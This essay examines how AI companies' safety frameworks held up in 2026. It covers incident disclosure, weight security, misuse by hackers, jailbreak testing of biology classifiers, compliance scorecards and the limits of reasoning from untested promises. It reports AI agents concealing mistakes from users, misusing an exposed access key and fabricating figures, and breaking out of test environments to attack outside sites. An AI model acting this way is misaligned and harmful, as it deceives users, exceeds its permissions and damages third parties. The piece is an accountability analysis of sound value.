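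On 16 September OpenAI introduced a new approach to reporting misalignment and published six cases under it. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and less frequent than ideal (IT-Online, *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*, 2026). Most of the cases came up during development and testing, and several had no effect outside the company (Martin, *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, 2026). In one case, models had written themselves notes about concealing mistakes from users.

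At least one incident did reach outside. A model looking up earnings figures for a Californian county found an exposed access key, used it without permission, and then made up the figures when it still could not find them. OpenAI discovered this on 25 May, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* (2026). The public heard of it 114 days later. OpenAI found two of the other incidents the same day it discovered this one, and two more dated from 9 July and 9 August.

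Under the new approach, OpenAI will publish cases even before it has fixed the behaviour, which should shorten these delays. It will prioritise new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge its assumptions about safety. Other researchers can learn most from such cases, but the reports will be a poor basis for counting incidents because OpenAI might not publish repeated intrusions of a familiar kind.

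By 25 September OpenAI had also said that it notifies the organisations involved if a model may have bypassed their security controls or made their service less available, or if misaligned behaviour had a negative effect on their site. The company generally withholds names. The public learned from newspaper reports that the US departments of Commerce and Education were among those affected. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) reported that the review was still going on.

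OpenAI had first seen the July attack on Hugging Face mainly as a security matter, but in the same statement it attributed the attack to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". If misalignment caused the worst security breach, the company can no longer decide what to disclose promptly by separating security incidents from misalignment.

### What the companies have promised to report

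None of this clearly put OpenAI in breach of its framework, which sets no deadlines for telling outsiders beyond those in law. The framework is mainly about severe harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single event, and no case in the table came close to that. Nothing in the framework's wording would have made 29 days too long for Australia.

In September, Anthropic said it was setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. Like OpenAI's new approach, this is mainly about informing the public and other researchers. But an organisation whose systems have been broken into needs a private warning within days. Anthropic gave its victims such a warning in July and OpenAI gave one to Hugging Face, so both companies know how to do it. If they stated a time limit, it would be clearer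 whether they intend to do it every time. Australia now plans to impose a time limit by law.

### Did the incidents change the companies' estimates of risk?

In its first account of its own incidents, on 30 July, Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, because Claude had been wrongly told that it was offline. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models, an internal research model, had stopped when it identified its target as real.

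By September Anthropic had withdrawn much of this. Mythos 5 had ignored considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic's researchers replayed the episode with clearer evidence, the model more readily admitted that it might do real harm, but it behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by chance, because it continued the attack in most replays. Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written, and explained that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

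So disclosing quickly had a drawback, but not for the victims. They needed to know that someone had been in their systems, and Anthropic could tell them that on 27 July without understanding why Claude had done it. OpenAI could have given Australia the same kind of warning in August.

In its second risk report, published on 14 August between the two accounts, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It cited "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic added that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

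Raising a rating while standing by the argument for the lower one is defensible, though it may look odd. The incidents surprised Anthropic, whose pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. People have reason to trust their argument less when it has failed to predict something, even if they can't find the faulty step.

Anthropic's system cards moved in the same direction. The card for Claude Opus 5 in July rated the overall risk from misalignment "very low", and the card for Opus 5.5 in September rated it "low". The higher rating probably reflects lower confidence in the assessment, and need not mean that the models were getting worse. In a simulated version of one of the faulty tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and the later Mythos 5.1. The change in rating is still small. Anthropic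 wrote in September that the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences of such failures could be, but it kept the label it had chosen in August, before most of that analysis.

Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons because it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The report also described an unintended access path to some of Anthropic's models that had stayed open for several weeks. As with the intrusions, the company took a long time to discover the problem but then acted quickly, containing it within 90 minutes of learning about it.

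Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he had been wrong to be sceptical of risk reports, because Anthropic had revealed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose. He made this conditional on Anthropic not leaving out the worst facts. Even an honest report, however, can include only what the company has noticed.

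## Have the defences against theft and misuse faced real attackers?

The companies' own agents caused most of the trouble in 2026, but the companies wrote their frameworks mainly to guard against people, such as thieves trying to copy model weights and customers seeking help with a weapon. Most of the public detail about these defences comes from Anthropic. The Next Web noted in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so Anthropic features prominently in the record because of its candour as well as its failures.

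### What ASL-3 promises

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a deployment standard, meant to stop people with access to a model from misusing it, and a security standard, meant to stop anyone from stealing the model.

The security standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The 2025 text covers activists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, ordinary employees, and governments that attack widely without singling Anthropic out. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, as well as about ten private groups with similar resources. Since May 2025 it has also excluded insiders who can get access to the systems that process the weights. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable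 states would take more investment in security than it had made so far. According to ai.rud.is, it added in August that no other frontier developer could defend against them either.

RAND's scale has five levels, from stopping amateurs (level 1) to withstanding the top-priority operations of the most capable states (level 5). Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 4 is meant to stop the routine operations of leading intelligence services. ASL-3 most resembles level 3, but it doesn't cover the insiders who are best placed to steal a model.

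### The change of 14 May 2025

Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders eight days before it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. The new text defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition therefore doesn't depend on the person's skill.

Anthropic mainly argued that weight theft adds little to the biological danger at this level. It argued separately that, at its threshold for automated AI research, it expected the danger to come from a model sabotaging the company from within, which does not require stealing the weights.

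Critics objected that Anthropic had weakened the standard at the last minute, and that outsiders did not know what fraction of its employees could get access. The second objection is more important. If a few dozen engineers qualify, the exclusion is modest, but if most technical staff can request access, the standard hardly covers theft by employees. Anthropic's reasons for the change would have been just as good in October 2024, when it clarified which attackers the standard covered. Anthropic did not explain in its record of changes why it acted a week before the standard took effect.

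Six months later, Oliver Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) that Anthropic was probably breaking even the narrower promise. Claude runs in many data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The standard covers corporate espionage teams, and Habryka thought such a team could probably extract the weights if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered it to. He estimated a chance of about 6 per cent that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He did not think Anthropic had been especially reckless, but he thought it had promised more in its policy than it delivered.

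Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 in all its cloud environments. Holden Karnofsky replied that the May amendment put Habryka's scenario out of scope. His argument holds only if "insider" can include people at other companies. Habryka said nobody he had asked outside Anthropic read the word that way, and that this reading would exclude perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of the 50 to 100 he had expected. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He later said he considered partner staff in scope if they could physically reach the machines but were not authorised to access the weights.

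That last reply undermines his first one, because an executive who orders a theft but has no authorised access would again be an outside attacker, and Anthropic would have promised to withstand the attempt. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. The February 2026 risk report repeats the old definition almost word for word and still does not specify whether an insider has to work for Anthropic.

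### What a clean record shows about theft

The value of a company's report that nobody has stolen its weights depends on who might have tried. A criminal gang that had stolen a leading model would probably try to sell it or demand a ransom, so the company would find out even if its alarms had failed. An intelligence service would keep the theft secret and could use the model for years. The lack of a known theft is therefore some evidence that the attackers ASL-3 covers have not succeeded, though they may never have tried. It is very weak evidence about the attackers ASL-3 excludes.

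It would help to know more about the systems for detecting theft. Anthropic lists ten controls, one of which limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. The weights run to several terabytes, so this limit should make copying them slower and easier to notice. But ai.rud.is found that the August risk report withholds caveats about six of the ten controls without identifying which six. There may be good security reasons for this, but it means outsiders can't tell which controls have known weaknesses.

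In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents gained administrator access to a research cluster before staff shut them down. This is some evidence of how an AI company's internal defences hold up against a skilled intruder, though not direct evidence about the model weights, which a company may guard separately. It gives little reason to think that the same network would have kept out a skilled human attacker.

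Anthropic expects stealing the weights to become comparatively more attractive as it checks customers more strictly and closes other routes to an unguarded model. It also has more places to defend as it adds computing capacity at providers whose security varies.

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights by training its own model on that model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic removed protection against distillation from its lower security standard, ASL-2, in October 2024 because the models under that standard were not yet dangerous enough to need it. By August 2026, Anthropic was rewriting some of the reasoning its models display so that other models would learn less from training on it.

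Anthropic tested the defences by training models on the altered text. The models gained clearly less skill in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to get around them. These were the company's own experiments, so they are weaker evidence than a real attack by a determined rival would be.

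### A way into Mythos Preview

Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model was skilled at hacking. A small group that communicated through a private Discord channel gained access on the day Anthropic announced the programme for those organisations, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that one member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and that the group also used information from a breach at Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to train AI.

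Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported about two weeks later that the group had used the model continuously and still had access, but had not used it for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor's environment.

The August risk report probably describes the same episode, since the month, the model and the role of contractors all match. In that account, contractors at data-labelling firms used a flaw in a data collection platform to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and confirmed that nobody had taken model weights or customer data.

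The episode did not break the promise about weights, because using a model through a vendor's system does not involve copying it. Nor did the RSP require Anthropic to restrict access, since it has no threshold for hacking. But for two weeks, people without permission could use Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The Next Web reports that it was running on the vendor's system without the classifiers that block dangerous biology, which are a central part of ASL-3.

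The group says it meant no harm, but criminals with help from the same contractor might have had the same two weeks of access. Anthropic's main way of keeping the model from hackers failed against people who were probably much less capable than the adversaries the company feared.

### Hackers who used Claude

A more capable adversary had already used one of Anthropic's ordinary products. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. GTG-1002 used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, although the credentials it reported obtaining were sometimes invalid.

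Claude's training to refuse harmful requests did not stop the group, which disguised the purpose of its requests. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The monitoring and response worked, but only after some break-ins had succeeded.

Almost all of this comes from Anthropic's own account. The company did not publish the technical traces that would have let other security teams look for the same attackers and check its claims. Although the campaign embarrassed Anthropic, the company had reason to disclose it, because it showed that Anthropic's monitoring could catch a state-backed group. Outsiders cannot tell how many similar groups the company has missed.

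The GTG-1002 campaign hardly involved the RSP's safeguards, because ASL-3's deployment measures are mainly for chemical and biological weapons. It tested Anthropic's ordinary enforcement of its rules for customers. The campaign is therefore poor evidence about whether Anthropic keeps the promises in its framework, although it shows how well the company can catch a skilled user who is deceiving it.

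In September, Anthropic (2026) published a threat intelligence report on further misuse that it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company argues that AI poses a greater danger by letting attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources, than by producing new attack tools in bulk. The offenders in every case used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, so the cases provide little evidence about the safeguards around Fable and Mythos, models that Anthropic considers more dangerous.

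Other attackers have taken over legitimate customers' accounts and used Claude against those customers' own systems. Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic cites this as a reason to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, even for customers who had arranged for it to keep none.

### Who has tried to get past the biology filters?

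It is harder to find out whether the biology classifiers have stopped a real attacker. A blocked request may come from a student, a tester or someone planning an attack, and the block alone doesn't show which. Verifying that a safeguard had prevented an attack would require evidence of what the person intended and could have done, which would more likely come from a police investigation than from a company's logs.

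Anthropic has instead tracked how easily an offender could find a way around the classifiers. In 2025 it expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than 10–20% of days. By February 2026 it knew of no such jailbreaks since it introduced the classifiers in May 2025. Paid testers and other outside researchers had found jailbreaks, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent. Firms it hires to search hidden parts of the internet had found no universal jailbreaks, but Anthropic conceded that they might have missed the places where people share them.

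This is encouraging evidence about attackers who rely on publicly known jailbreaks, whom Anthropic considers the most likely kind, but it is much less informative about someone who finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it was also using slower classifiers to scan past conversations, which could identify jailbreaks that people were using. By February it had given these scans lower priority because they were not "actionable enough". The company may have been right that the scans did little to protect anyone directly, but they were also a way to learn whether the main defence was failing.

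Some users are exempt from the classifiers. One life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users have them. Anthropic also offers its government models without the classifiers to people with US Secret or Top Secret clearances who work on accredited networks. Exemptions let scientists do legitimate work, but they make safety depend on vetting users.

The vetting was much weaker for the contractors who rate and talk to Anthropic's models. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biology classifiers did not run on the platforms these contractors used. About 50,000 people had access, and most could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admits that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

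The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search what people had written in 133 million exchanges. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from people deliberately testing the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful could have served either harmless or harmful ends.

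This accidentally tested what happens without the filters. If 50,000 loosely vetted people made no evident attempt at a weapon in eleven months, a year without an attack by ordinary customers would not show that the filters had stopped anyone. The comparison is imperfect because the contractors were at work, they are greatly outnumbered by customers, and most of their conversations were short, whereas Anthropic expects a novice to need help over weeks or months. Still, when very few people attempt something, a lack of disasters is weak evidence that a safeguard against it works.

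The gap also appears to have breached Anthropic's policy. From October 2024, the policy allowed Anthropic to use different safeguards for internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users, but required "a combination of access controls and monitoring". On these platforms, the vendors' screening was too weak and the classifiers' flags went unrecorded. Williams and Freund list maintaining at least ASL-3 protections among the promises Anthropic still makes regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic's own configuration caused it to fall short of that promise before any attacker is known to have tested the protections on those platforms.

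### Which defences have met a capable adversary?

Anthropic's monitoring for hackers has faced a real attacker, GTG-1002, and detected the group after it had broken into some of its targets. An apparently harmless group got past the restriction on Mythos Preview with a contractor's help. The evidence that the biology classifiers are hard to defeat comes mainly from testers, and Anthropic has no reliable way of knowing whether a competent terrorist has ever tried to defeat them. Anthropic has tested its defences against distillation in its own experiments.

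Weight security is the hardest defence to judge, because the most capable thieves are the least likely to leave a trace. Anthropic does not claim that ASL-3 would stop a state that set out to steal its weights. Anthropic says GTG-1002 worked for a state that was already willing to have its hackers use Anthropic's products.

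## How far can outsiders tell whether commitments are kept?

A promise to publish a document is the easiest kind for an outsider to check. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, name six companies that had promised a safety framework but not published one, including Mistral, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). They did the study for SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, a scorecard of nine companies, still recommended that Mistral and Z.ai publish a framework.

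### Late and missing reports

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, but Gallagher describes it as mostly placeholders. The fuller version came out in August, six months after the company's own deadline. In July, between the two, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results, as Stelling and colleagues point out. The August version also left out specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft, and Grok 4 exceeded those thresholds on tests of hacking ability. Neither account includes an explanation from xAI.

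It is harder to say whether Google broke a promise over the updated Deep Think. A spokesperson said the company had carried out additional safety evaluations, but outsiders have no other evidence that it did. According to Stelling and colleagues, Google DeepMind's framework did not commit the company to publishing evaluation results, so Google may have done everything it promised.

A law can create more duties that outsiders can check for themselves. The EU requires developers to publish summaries of their models' training data. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the AI Accountability Lab, an Irish research group, lists the models that lack one. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The missing summary was not clearly a breach, because OpenAI would not need a separate one if it had built Sol on Luna, and the researchers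 did not know whether it had.

### Scoring what companies disclose

Most commitments are about conduct inside a company, so outsiders have to rely on what the company publishes. The largest attempt to check such commitments covers eight voluntary ones that companies made to the White House. Fifteen companies signed them in 2023, and Apple signed in 2024. The commitments overlapped with the safety frameworks in areas such as testing for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights.

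*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks and news reports. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed about 76 per cent of the time. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. They attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' ambiguous wording.

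The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent and Apple lowest with 13 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (One passage in the paper gives the average as 22.9 per cent, but 17 matches the individual scores.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest on this, with two of three points each. Only Anthropic had disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats.

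A company that guards its weights carefully but publishes nothing about it would score zero. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could keep the other seven without telling anyone. Secrecy can also be sensible, since a detailed description of the defences would help a thief. The eleven zeros show that the public could not check weight security at those companies, but they are almost no evidence of how good it was.

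The method can also be too generous. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them.

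A high score also doesn't show that the commitment changed what a company did. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which they have a commercial reason to do anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did about each part of it. The report would be most useful if companies also identified which of those actions they would not have taken without the commitment.

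### Wording that is hard to check

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, decides how much risk to accept, reduces it, and organises its decisions. Because the researchers scored only the text of each framework, a company could score well without following it.

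The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. They are so low partly because the researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard, based on industries with decades of practice. But a framework that combined the best existing provision on each criterion would score 54 per cent, so known solutions exist for many of the gaps. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, before the rewrite of February 2026. The study discloses that SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

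Stelling and colleagues found that it is difficult to determine whether a company has kept a vague commitment. For example, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework says that the company's safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". Nothing an outsider could observe would break this clause, because DeepMind complies if it updates a safety case, and if it never does, it can say that it did not consider an update necessary.

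Naver, a South Korean internet company, sets a much clearer rule in its framework. It commits to evaluating its models every three months, or sooner if their performance increases sixfold. Outsiders could check the three-month deadline if they knew the evaluation dates. The sixfold condition is harder to check because it depends on how Naver measures performance. Even with a checkable deadline, Naver's framework scored only 10 per cent overall.

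Some companies have replaced clauses that outsiders could check with vaguer ones. In the previous version of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that a safety case "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models". It also named three internal councils, which it later replaced with an "appropriate governance function". xAI committed in its draft to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but in the final version it wrote only that "we may notify" them. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. They contrast the changes with Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, which Anthropic explained at length.

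California's Senate Bill 53 may have made precise promises legally riskier than vague ones, because a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

Just before that law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher argues that this framework is legally binding but less detailed than Anthropic's RSP, which is not legally binding. In her view, the framework sets out levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. If she is right, an outsider might show that Anthropic had broken its RSP and still have no legal violation to report to a regulator.

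Publishing a safety report does not settle disputes about a framework's wording either. OpenAI published a report with GPT-5.3-Codex, but critics disagreed with the company about what its framework required. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the model "completed our full testing and governance process".

### Lapses that companies have admitted

Some of the best evidence of broken commitments comes from the companies that broke them. In October 2024, Anthropic listed four lapses, all in how or when it had run its evaluations, which outsiders can rarely observe. It could tell that it had finished one round three days late only because its policy set a three-month limit. Anthropic said that the extra days had produced better evaluations, and that it had learned to make its policies more flexible and track its compliance better.

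The first lesson makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether a company kept its commitments, because a more flexible rule is harder to break. The second could help, but only if Anthropic publishes what it finds. Later admissions, such as Anthropic's about the gap in its biology classifiers and OpenAI's about the warnings before the Hugging Face attack, were more serious. Outsiders would probably not have learned the details if the companies had kept quiet.

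A list of admitted lapses is a poor measure of how often a company breaks its rules. The company decides how hard to look, what counts as a lapse and how serious it was. A company that has admitted nothing may have complied perfectly or may never have checked, so Anthropic's longer list is not a reason to rank it below such a company.

Employees can see more than outsiders, and some frameworks give them a way to report it. Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible breaches anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. In March 2026 the company announced that it had expanded the reporting channels and created a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed, eight scored 10 per cent or less for encouraging staff to speak up. An internal report reaches the public only if the company publishes it or the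 employee discloses it outside the company.

Anthropic's roadmap of safety goals raises a similar difficulty. In April 2026 the company announced that it had met two of the goals, which were to launch a set of ambitious research projects and to complete an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Outsiders can see that Anthropic says it finished the report, but they can't judge whether the report was any good.

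### Did good scores go with better conduct in 2026?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published the broadest recent scorecards. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The indicators cover much more than whether companies keep their promises. For example, one is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe.

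The earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* came out in December 2025, so its ranking predates the incidents of 2026. The table lists both editions alongside the two studies.

| Scorecard | What it assesses | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google or Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Published evidence of keeping the White House commitments | 80% | 83% | 77% | 67% | Not assessed |
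| Stelling and colleagues | Text of the safety framework | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% | 16% |
| Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Safety practices in general | C+ | C+ | C | D | D |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Safety practices in general | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |

The scorecards broadly agree on which companies lead, but they rank the others differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, which also considers research and other conduct, gave DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

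The July edition cannot show whether its grades predicted how companies would handle the summer's incidents, since its evidence ends on 3 June. The December ranking could in principle be compared with what followed, but there is too little evidence for a fair test. Anthropic, which ranked first, warned its victims much sooner than OpenAI, which ranked second, warned Australia. That fits the ranking, but OpenAI warned Hugging Face even faster than Anthropic warned its victims. Google ranked third, and the dates needed to judge its response are not public.

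The number of incidents would be an even worse test. The leading companies have the most capable models, which are better at breaking out of a test environment, and OpenAI and Anthropic searched their old records for incidents. A company that had weaker models and never searched its records could have no known incidents and still get a failing grade.

The July edition shows that a grade can measure the wrong thing. OpenAI led the category for risk assessment because it ran a broad set of evaluations and worked with a range of outside testers. Within weeks, agents in one of its evaluations had attacked Hugging Face. The category rewarded thorough testing, but the attack depended on how well OpenAI contained its models during the tests.

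Another category the experts graded, existential safety, was more relevant to the problem because it includes how companies monitor and control models in internal use. No company scored above D+, so the grades were of little help in predicting which company would have an accident. The category also covers research and long-term strategy, so the low grades were not a specific warning about test environments. The Institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before using a model widely rather than afterwards, which was good advice in light of what followed.

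These grades also depend on whether companies answer the Institute's survey. Five of the nine did. For the first time since the Index began, xAI did not, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The Institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, must assume companies' official reports are true, and cannot assess what they spend on protecting model weights.

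None of these scorecards measures whether following a framework reduces harm. According to Gallagher, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 experts from 30 countries, found in February that the frameworks' effectiveness remained uncertain and that outside assessments of compliance were limited. Incidents since then have revealed a good deal about particular safeguards, such as OpenAI's network isolation, which failed twice. They have done less to make up for the shortage of outside assessments, because most of what the public knows about the companies' decisions still comes from the companies.

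## What can an untested commitment show?

Many of the promises in the safety frameworks have never been tested. There is no clear public case of a company stopping work on a model that its leaders wanted to continue, and outsiders do not know whether a capable thief has ever tried to steal a leading company's model weights. Some people still draw conclusions about these promises from the lack of a catastrophe so far, and others from harmful incidents that have occurred.

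### Two arguments that fail

The optimistic argument goes like this:

1. Leading AI companies have had safety frameworks since 2023.
2. No AI disaster has happened in that time.
3. If the frameworks did not work, a disaster would probably have happened by now.
4. Therefore the frameworks work.

The weak point is the claim that a disaster would have happened by now. As late as April 2025, OpenAI judged that its models could not yet cause severe harm in biology or cybersecurity even without safeguards, so for about half of the period there was little for a framework to prevent. A disaster may also have been unlikely because very few people want to make a biological weapon, and those who do still need materials, skill and time. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse among some 50,000 contractors who had used its models for months without the biology filters.

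The claim that there has been no disaster is true if it means mass deaths, but it leaves out undetected failures. A stolen copy of a model might do no visible harm for years, and the companies discovered many of the 2026 intrusions only when they searched their old records.

The pessimistic argument is shorter:

1. A company with a safety framework had a serious incident.
2. A framework worth having would have prevented it.
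3. Therefore frameworks are worthless.

A useful framework may fail to prevent an incident because the incident falls outside what it covers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, but OpenAI's main safeguards against misuse applied to models it had released. A framework may also limit the damage from an incident it doesn't prevent. Anyone who claims this benefit has to identify the measure that limited the damage and show that the company took it because of the framework. That would be difficult for the Hugging Face attack, since the outside investigators could not establish why it wound down.

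A company that says an incident was out of scope answers the accusation that it broke its rules, but it also strengthens the criticism that those rules covered the wrong things.

### Illustration: three quiet years

The numbers in this illustration and the next two are invented. They show how the inferences work and are not estimates for any company.

Suppose serious incidents happen to a company at random, at an average rate of 0.2 a year, or one every five years. The chance of three years without one is e^(−0.2 × 3), or about 55 per cent. The quality of the company's response plan does not affect this chance, because the plan matters only after an incident has begun. Three years without an incident therefore provide no evidence about whether the plan is good.

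Quiet years can be evidence that safeguards prevent incidents, but that evidence accumulates slowly. Suppose good safeguards would halve the rate to 0.1 a year. The chance of three quiet years would then be 74 per cent instead of 55. After three such years, someone who started at even odds that the safeguards were good should move to 57 per cent. The record would become really surprising for a company with poor safeguards only after about 15 quiet years, which such a company would have a less than 5 per cent chance of achieving. Frameworks and models change so quickly that a record that long would mostly concern versions no longer in use.

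The calculation also assumes that outsiders hear about every incident. If the company has poor safeguards and notices only half of its incidents, the chance that outsiders hear about none in three years is again 74 per cent, so a public record with no incidents could reflect either good safeguards or bad detection.

### Illustration: three successes

Real tests are more informative than years without incidents, but a few of them do not prove much. Suppose a company has handled three incidents well. Assume that the incidents were independent and that the company had the same unknown chance, p, of failing each time. The chance of three successes is (1 − p)³, which falls to 5 per cent when p is 63 per cent. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 63 per cent, so a company that usually fails could have this record by luck.

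Lowering the bound to 10 per cent would take 29 successes in a row, and lowering it to 5 per cent would take 59. No AI company is likely to have that many serious incidents.

Real incidents are also seldom independent. If the same on-call team handles three similar alerts in one month under the same rules, that is closer to one test than to three. A failure can be much more informative than a success, since it disproves any claim that the response always works and often reveals why it failed. OpenAI staff's decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue revealed a weakness in the company's response rules that a run of well-handled alerts might have hidden.

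### Illustration: a promise and a costly stop

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company would accept a costly stop for safety. The company then publishes a promise to do so. A company that would stop might publish such a promise with probability 0.9. One that would not stop might still publish it with probability 0.7, because the promise earns goodwill and requires little of the company until it has to stop. The observer's estimate should rise to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or 56 per cent.

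Suppose instead that the company has done something costly, such as holding back a valuable model. If a company willing to bear the cost would do this with probability 0.8, and an unwilling one with probability 0.2, our belief that the company is willing rises to 80 per cent. The costly act is four times as likely to come from a willing company as from an unwilling one, compared with about 1.3 times for the promise.

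On the same assumptions, a company's refusal to publish a promise is more informative than the promise. A willing company would refuse with probability 0.1 and an unwilling one with probability 0.3, so a refusal should lower the observer's belief that the company is willing from 50 to 25 per cent. This is a reason to press companies that have no framework, even for observers who are sceptical of the companies that have one.

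The 0.2 is the figure most open to dispute, because an unwilling company can have other reasons to stop. The pauses of 2026 were costly, but OpenAI's summer pause came soon after its own agents had attacked another company, when even reluctant leaders might have stopped. If the chance of reluctant leaders stopping was 0.5 rather than 0.2, the pause would raise belief only to 62 per cent.

### Why promises weaken when the cost falls due

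Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce but no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. A promise to pause can easily become time-inconsistent. When a company publishes the promise, it gains the trust of employees, customers and officials and gives up almost nothing. By the time a model reaches the threshold for pausing, the company has already had much of the benefit and all the sacrifices are still to come, so even leaders who made the promise sincerely may find good reasons to reconsider.

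Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear deterrence, discussed this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). One of his examples is a kidnapper who would like to release his victim but fears the victim will go to the police. The victim promises to keep quiet and means it, but both know he will have no reason to keep the promise once he is free. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose him if he talked. The promise becomes believable once someone else can punish the victim for breaking it.

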